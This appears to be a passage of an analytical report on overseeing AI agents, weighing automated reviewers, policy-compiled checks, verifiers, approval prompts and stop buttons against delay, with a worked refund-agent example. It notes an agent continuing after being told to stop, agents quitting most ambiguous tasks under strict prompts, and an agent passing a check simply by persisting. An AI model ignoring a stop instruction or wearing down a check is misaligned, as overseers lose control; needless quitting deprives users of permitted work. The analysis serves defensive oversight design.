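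These percentages could differ even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those would contain serious harm. If they flagged 2,600 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also triggered flags, the share would be 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't publish how many sessions of each kind there were or what share it flagged, so outsiders can't rule this out.

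Users also chose their own mode, and those who picked auto mode may have done different work or been more experienced. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being at least as safe as ordinary manual approval, but it can't prove that.

### Checks compiled from a written policy

Auto mode has to work out what a user wants from a conversation, but a business with a written policy can give its reviewer more precise questions. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which turns such a policy into checks before the agent starts work. A language model reads the policy and writes two kinds of check for each tool that changes something. Code checks facts in the records, such as dates and amounts. Yes-or-no questions cover the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed a cancellation.

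During a run, a smaller model called Kev answers the questions with probabilities. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. If the code finds a violation or the answers break the policy's rule, JevAct returns the call to the agent with an explanation.

JevAct gives an agent two chances to revise a change to the records, then runs its next proposal without another check. This prevents the agent from getting stuck, but an agent can get past JevAct by persisting, so it isn't a true checkpoint. A shop that used it for refunds should send the third attempt to a person instead.

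The tests measured completed tasks, not prevented harm, as POLAR's did. In one test, GPT-4.1 handled the same 50 simulated airline requests once with each version of the gate.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Full gate | 72.0% |
| Program code only | 68.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Every change returned once without a check | 50.0% |

Program code seems to provide most of the benefit, though with only 50 tasks, small differences mean little. Simply making GPT-4.1 try again didn't help, but another agent, gpt-oss-120b, gained as much from random or automatic requests to reconsider as from the full gate.

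All eight agents did better with JevAct on a set of telecoms tasks, where JevAct also checks whether the agent is giving up too early. The share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed in all three attempts rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. But when a different model played the customer, the change was −1.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −7.9 to +4.4.

Checks based on written policies also miss many mistakes. Of 101 incorrect calls in the development data, 42 violated nothing the compiled questions checked, because the questions covered the policy but not the customer's request. Even a perfect judge would have missed them. Anne's refund could be this kind of mistake, because it complies with the returns policy. The shop would still have to compare each complaint with the order.

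### Separate verifiers and agents that stop themselves

A general-purpose reviewer can help even without a written policy, because models often recognise dangers they ignore when they act. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 328 risky situations in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools. Models recognised the risks more than 98% of the time from a general description, but 60% to 88% of the time from a record of the risky run. As agents in the same situations, they behaved safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

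Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the model, the verifier, criticise each proposed action before it ran. Before this check, another step rewrote the details as a general description so that the verifier could use its information about risks. Averaged over eight models, the share of safe runs rose from 14% to 69%. Safety instructions in the agent's prompt alone raised it to 45%, so the verifier and the rewriting step added about 24 points.

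All of the models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may need less help. Every test situation was risky, so the results don't include a false-positive rate for ordinary work, though helpfulness scores stayed close to those with safety instructions alone. Tang and colleagues give their verifier the whole run in condensed form, while Anthropic removes the agent's words and the tool results from what auto mode's reviewer reads. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier for a model to judge, and the benefit of rewriting is consistent with that.

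An agent can also stop itself without a separate reviewer. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, using 12 models and 144 ToolEmu scenarios whose instructions left out important details. One prompt told the agent it could quit, and another told it it must quit if it lacked information or couldn't rule out harm.

| Model | Tasks it quit under the strict prompt | Safety score, from 0 to 3 | Helpfulness score, from 0 to 3 |
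|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

Across 12 models, the strict prompt raised safety by an average of 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Telling agents they could quit, without giving them the strict conditions, raised safety by only 0.17. Agents seem to need clear instructions about when to stop, and some models hardly respond even to those.

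An agent that quit 72% of its tasks would be useless in a shop, but these scenarios were designed to be ambiguous and dangerous. Bonagiri and colleagues didn't test how often the agents would abandon ordinary tasks. Telling an agent to quit when unsure suits the confusion between Anna and Anne, but only if the agent notices the ambiguity, and the instruction can get lost like any other rule in a prompt. Training can make caution more lasting. Tu and Tu's training made overreach rarer but didn't eliminate it.

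### Whether a check respects permission

A fair test of an automated reviewer also includes actions that it should allow. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test by keeping each action the same and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund may be allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. A reviewer that always refused refunds would then make as many errors as one that always allowed them.

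Two of eight automated reviewers judged all 160 test cases correctly. They were Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, which applies policies supplied by its user. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, allowed 72 of 80 forbidden actions. A content filter is unsuitable for this task because a forbidden refund contains no harmful language.

The two perfect scores are far better than auto mode's results on AmPermBench. The tests used different models and tasks, and they also gave the reviewers different information. Jing and colleagues gave each reviewer the policy and the evidence of permission, while auto mode's classifier had to judge without the results that would show who owned a job. This missing information may explain many of auto mode's errors on ambiguous requests.

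Some apparent refusals were formatting failures. When Jing and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, for a detailed written review, it often answered in a format the software couldn't read, so the software blocked the action. In one run, the reviewer stopped all 80 forbidden actions, 58 of them only because its answers were unreadable, and let through just 10 of 80 permitted ones. Anyone counting only blocked forbidden actions would have thought it was excellent. When forced to use the correct format, the model still stopped every forbidden action in that run and let through 71 permitted ones. In other runs, the corrected version let through up to six forbidden actions.

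Adding a second automated reviewer can also do more harm than good. On 1,215 requests from public examples of access rules, Qwen3.5-27B approved one forbidden request and refused 10 permitted ones. When Jing and colleagues required Safeguard's approval as well, the two together stopped the forbidden request but refused another 171 permitted ones. At the shop, a second reviewer that wrongly refused requests at the same rate would block more than a fifth of the correct refunds that the first had approved.

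## Balancing protection against delay and interruption

A check can block a correct refund, use computing time for automated review, delay a refund until a person answers, and take up that person's attention. The shop should measure these four effects separately, because a change that reduces one can increase another. For example, if the reviewer goes home at five, refunds take up none of their attention overnight, but every refund that needs approval waits until morning.

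*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the attention a notification takes from the attention needed to answer it. The shop's 30-second figure covers only the answer. If each prompt also broke the person's concentration for a minute, 10 prompts spread over a day would take 15 minutes instead of five.

### How long a run takes

The expected duration of a run is its execution time, plus the automated checks, plus the wait for people:

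T = E + n × c + m × (r + q × A)

Here E is the execution time, n is the number of calls that an automated check reviews, and c is the time per check. The run sends m prompts to a person, who takes r to answer each one. The chance that the person is away when a prompt arrives is q, and A is the average time until they return.

Published measurements give a rough idea of E. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which describes an automated reviewer, reports that an agent using GPT-5.5 took 3.75 seconds per step, or 75 seconds for 20 calls. *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026) cites an earlier finding that tools account for 35% to 61% of an agent's total latency. Two minutes is therefore a reasonable assumption for one refund run.

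The time per check, c, depends mostly on how much text the reviewer writes. The filter in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) outputs only "allow" or "block". *StepGuard* (2026) describes a reviewer that writes about 195 tokens (short pieces of text) per call. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a general model as a judge. TRIAD, the system in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), sends its objections back to the agent, which revises its plan.

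| Automated check | Average or median time per call | Added to a run of 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| *Persona Guardrail* | 0.02 s | Under 1 s |
| Llama Guard 3, as measured in *SAFETY SENTRY* | 0.15 s | 3 s |
| *StepGuard* | 0.60 s | 12 s |
| Model judge in *Agent-Sentry* | 1.2 s | 24 s |
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.57 s | 31 s |
| TRIAD | 5.1 s | 102 s |

The tests used different hardware and tasks, so small differences between their results mean little. A faster check can also leave more work for the reviewer. Llama Guard returns only a verdict, so whoever reviews a flagged call has to read the whole record. SAFETY SENTRY takes 1.4 seconds longer but supplies a reason and, where useful, a question for the user.

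A reviewer at their desk adds 30 seconds per prompt, about as much as SAFETY SENTRY adds to the entire run, but one who is away adds far more. If complaints arrive evenly around the clock and the shop's only reviewer works eight hours a day, two thirds of the prompts arrive outside working hours and wait eight hours on average. The average delay per prompt from the reviewer's absence, q × A, is then 5 hours and 20 minutes. An automated check would have to take 16 minutes per call to delay a run by that much. Even a reviewer who is away 10% of the time and takes an hour on average to return adds an average of six minutes per prompt.

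The formula overstates the wait when a run sends several prompts close together, because a reviewer who has just answered one is probably still there for the next.

Many businesses can tolerate some delay. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of 20 case studies could run without anyone waiting for the result. Voice agents are an exception because the caller is waiting. The refund agent answers emails, so the shop has little reason to choose a less accurate automated check to save a few seconds, but much more reason to avoid unnecessary prompts at night.

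### What a false stop costs

The harm from a false stop depends on whether the agent can continue. In Claude Code's auto mode, a blocked agent usually tries another way, so a false stop adds one retry. If every false stop ended the run instead, and auto mode's fast filter reviewed the eight calls in each of the refund agent's runs that change something, its 8.5% false-positive rate would end about half of the runs early. The full two-stage check, with a 0.4% rate, would end about 3% early.

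Someone has to examine blocked calls to find out how many were blocked by mistake, because a count alone doesn't show this. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But if each session had about 26 reviewed calls, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would be enough to produce a block in 10% of sessions.

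### Three policies for the refund agent

The shop could ask a person about every call, about every email and refund, or only about refunds above $125. In this example, one refund in ten is assumed to be that large.

| Policy | Prompts per day | Attention per day | Cost per day | Expected errors per day that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at every call | 2,000 | 16.7 hours | $1,000 | 0 |
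| Ask at emails and refunds | 300 | 2.5 hours | $150 | 8.5 |
| Ask at refunds above $125 | 10 | 5 minutes | $5 | 9.95 |

Asking for approval at every call puts every error in front of a reviewer, but reviewers would still miss some. If they caught 80%, two of the day's 10 errors would get through. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, between eight and nine would get through. The policy would also require more than two full-time reviewers. One person working eight hours could answer 960 prompts, enough for 48 runs, so the backlog would grow by 52 runs a day. Staff would soon want to switch the prompts off. Zhong and colleagues found that some coding-agent users did so to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

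If the agent asks for approval only before sending emails and issuing refunds, six wrong reads and 2.5 wrong writes a day go unreviewed. A reviewer may still notice a wrong read if it leads to a wrong refund and the approval prompt shows the original complaint. Most of the wrong writes can be repaired.

If the shop requires review only for large refunds, the reviewer will see a refund that went wrong at the last step about once every 20 days. Whether to skip review of the other 90 refunds depends on how often earlier mistakes make them wrong. Refunds average $40, so if the 10 large ones average $175, the small ones average $25. At an error rate of 0.5%, wrong small refunds cost about $11 a day, and reviewing all 90 would cost $45. But if every wrong read led to a wrong refund, the loss would be about $142 a day, and a reviewer who caught 80% of the errors would be well worth the $45. The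 shop should therefore find out how often its agent picks the wrong customer or order before it chooses the cheapest policy.

Caps and other fixed limits can contain many of the errors that the cheaper policies leave unreviewed.

| Unreviewed error | Limit | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The same small refund mistake, repeated | $6,000 in refunds over 24 hours | Mistakes within a normal day's total |
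| One large claim split into small ones | $125 per customer per week | Claims from several accounts |
| Emails to the wrong person | Two emails per run, only to the address on the complaint | Wrong information sent to the right person |
| Wrong changes to many records | 50 records per call | A wrong change to one record |
| Reads of unrelated records | Access only to the records the case needs | The wrong customer, chosen at the start |

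The best starting point looks like asking about large refunds, along with these limits and a program that compares the names on the complaint and the order. This combination takes five minutes of attention a day and would have stopped Anne's refund. But fewer prompts don't always save time, because the rules in Yan's experiment took time to set up and did not reliably reduce total time.

### Faster checks and grouped approvals

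If a check is worth keeping, the shop can often make it faster. The simplest way is to run independent checks at the same time. If a cap check, a name comparison and a model's review take 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5 seconds, they take 1.8 seconds one after another but 1.5 seconds in parallel.

A fast filter in front of a slow reviewer saves more time. If the filter takes f seconds, the reviewer takes s seconds and the filter passes on a share x of the calls, the average time per call is f + x × s. *Agent-Sentry* uses quick checks on where a call's data came from and sends only 3.1% of decisions to its model judge. This adds 0.073 seconds to an average run, compared with 2.40 seconds if the judge reviews everything. Anthropic's auto mode saves further time by giving its filter and its slower reviewer almost identical text, so the reviewer can reuse most of the filter's processing.

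Grouping approvals mainly saves the reviewer's attention. The refund agent could prepare the refund, the reply and the receipt together and show them on one screen, which would reduce 300 prompts a day to 100. If each screen took 45 seconds to read, the reviewer would spend 1.25 hours a day instead of 2.5. The reviewer could also compare the three recipients at a glance. Saving up prompts from different runs reduces interruptions further, but the first customer in the group has to wait until the last customer's request is ready.

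### Working while approval is pending

An agent can set a task aside while a person decides. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that contact people, describes two patterns. The agent can wait for the answer, which the protocol recommends mainly for permissions and urgent questions, or it can save its state, stop, and resume when the answer arrives. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) applies the second pattern to approvals. The system saves the complete request and gives the agent an identifier for it. The agent can then do other work, and approval releases the saved request unchanged.

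Doing other work during a wait saves as much time as the wait or the work takes, whichever is shorter. If the agent has 30 seconds of work left that doesn't depend on the refund, doing it during an eight-hour wait saves only 30 seconds. The main benefit to the shop is that other customers' runs can continue.

While waiting for a decision, the agent should choose work that will still be valid if the reviewer refuses. It can safely draft a reply, but it should not mark the order as refunded, because another run might rely on that record before anyone corrects it.

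The model by Wang, Liu and Wang shows how this affects the best time to ask. Several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. Each agent lacks a piece of information. In each period it can search old records for it or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also send the person a question. If p is the chance that the records contain the answer and α the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

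pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the chance that the next search succeeds falls from 30% to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, so searching soon stops being worthwhile. An agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking the person early, because it can work while it waits. The best order in which to answer the agents' questions depends on all the questions waiting, so agents can't find it by each rating the urgency of its own.

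In 864 synthetic cases, the policy the researchers derived from this model came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and cost 18% to 31% less than three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the system knows the probabilities, which a real shop would have to estimate. It also covers requests for missing information, not for permission. An agent can withdraw a question about a delivery date if it finds the date in old records, but it can't get approval for a $300 refund that way.

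### Running ahead of the check

Speculative execution goes further by letting the agent continue as if a check had succeeded and discarding the later work if the check fails. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that a single check on a language model's output could increase latency by a factor of up to 28.9. Its system therefore runs checks in the background and returns to the last verified output if a check changes the result too much. This reduced execution time by up to 48.7% compared with waiting for each check.

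Let V be the time a check takes, W the time the next work takes, and s the chance that the check leaves the output as it was. Waiting takes V + W. Running ahead takes only the longer of the two if the output stands, and V + W if it doesn't. The average saving is therefore

s × min(V, W)

If a check takes five seconds and the later work takes 10, running ahead saves four seconds on average when the check leaves 80% of outputs unchanged, but only half a second when it leaves 10% unchanged. Ro and colleagues found that most checks left 60% to 80% or more of outputs unchanged in writing, coding and mathematics tasks, but some left only 10% to 13% unchanged in tasks with tools. Running ahead may therefore save tool-using agents less time than the headline figure, and the discarded work still costs money.

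A refund also can't be undone the way a paragraph of text can. *AOSpec* (2026) runs predicted actions in sandboxes that can reverse changes to files and programs. It never runs actions ahead of time if it can't isolate their effects, which would rule out doing so for payments and emails to customers.

*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecAgent, which similarly separates reads from actions that change something. A small model drafts the run, carrying out reads immediately but holding the first action that would make a change. A large model then reviews the draft, keeps the steps before the first bad one and replaces that step. In one example, the small model proposes an exchange and the large model replaces it with the refund the customer wanted.

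| Simulated customer service | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, large model alone | 88.6% | 162 s |
| Retail, SpecAgent | 87.7% | 88 s |
| Airline, large model alone | 86.0% | 305 s |
| Airline, SpecAgent | 86.0% | 126 s |

Much of this saving comes from giving most of the work to a faster model, so the figures don't show that review adds no delay. When the researchers also held replies to the customer, or had the large model review every group of reads, retail runs took 2.5 to 3 times as long and the success rate fell. This supports letting reads run without review. But SpecAgent is fast partly because it also sends replies without review, which would be risky for a shop that can't recall an email. SpecAgent completed 10.5% of longer business tasks, compared with 15.2% for the large model alone.

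Guessing the agent's next action is another way to save time. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) had a fast model predict the next action and start it early, and kept the result only if the main model chose the same action. Up to 55% of predictions were right, and latency fell by up to 20%. They call the method lossless, meaning it doesn't change what the agent does. But when Wang, Liu and colleagues adapted the released code to the retail tasks, it completed only 48.5% of them and took longer than the large model alone. They were comparing the method with their own system, so the result needs independent confirmation, but it is a good reason to test such a method on real tasks before relying on it.

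### Watching the agent with a stop button

Some users stop approving actions in advance and instead watch the agent, ready to interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found this pattern among Claude Code users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with about 5% for new users.

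Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but the study doesn't show that the interruptions prevented harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and people who found the agent hard to supervise may have given up before their 750th session.

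Anthropic concludes that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The shop's 2,000 daily prompts support this. But Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its data were irreversible, whereas emails and refunds make up 15% of the refund agent's calls. Oversight that suits an average coding task may be too loose for an agent that pays customers.

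A stop button prevents only the harm that would have happened after someone presses it. If an action lasts D seconds and a person needs R seconds to notice and react, they can prevent at most 1 − R/D of the harm, or none if R is longer than D. If R is 30 seconds, someone watching from the start could have saved about 71% of the files in the 103-second deletion, but nothing in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. They also couldn't stop a single refund, which takes even less time.

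Monitoring works better for long runs, which are becoming more common. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The shop can also lengthen D on purpose, for example by limiting the rate of refunds. The button has to cut off the agent's tool calls in the harness, because an agent may carry on after being told to stop, as Summer Yue's did.

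### The claim of 25% more pull requests

Less friction should let people finish more work. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). It attributes the difference to fewer interruptions.

However, these users chose auto mode, and people who write a lot of code have the most to gain from fewer prompts. Suppose heavy users submit 12 pull requests a month and light users submit eight, whatever mode they use. If heavy users make up 75% of the auto mode group and 20% of the other group, the auto mode group averages 11 pull requests and the other group averages 8.8. Auto mode users then submit 25% more, even though the mode has no effect.

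Auto mode probably accounts for some of the difference, since waiting for approval takes time. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of users, the period or the same people's output before they switched. It also doesn't report how many of the extra changes colleagues accepted or how many contained faults. More pull requests mean more work for reviewers, so some of the attention saved on prompts may be spent on review instead. A company could test the claim by giving auto mode to randomly chosen teams first and comparing their accepted changes and later repairs with those of the other teams.

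### What a deployer should measure

A company that deploys an agent needs its own figures, because the published ones come from other tasks and users.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per completed task | Count them in the harness | The number also falls when users add broad "always allow" rules |
| Waiting time | Record when each prompt appears and when someone answers | An average hides the difference between day and night |
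| False stops | Have a person examine a sample of blocked calls | A count of all blocks includes the correct ones |
| Missed harm | Plant errors and compare records after each run | Complaints reveal only the harm that someone noticed |
| Disabled checks | Count sessions without prompts and rules that skip them | Users may leave prompts on and approve everything |

For approvals, Hsu and colleagues would also record how often reviewers edit or reject a request. If reviewers approve without checking, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company claims in its policy. For monitoring, they would measure how long a person takes to acknowledge an alert and to gain proper control, and what the agent does in the meantime. At the shop, that last measure could be the number of refunds the agent pays between an alert and the stop.

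Deployers may overlook how often users disable a check, because disabling it doesn't change its accuracy in tests. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions, a check that catches 89% of them when it is on, but is off in a quarter of sessions, stops about 67% overall. One that catches 80% and is off in 5% of sessions stops 76%.
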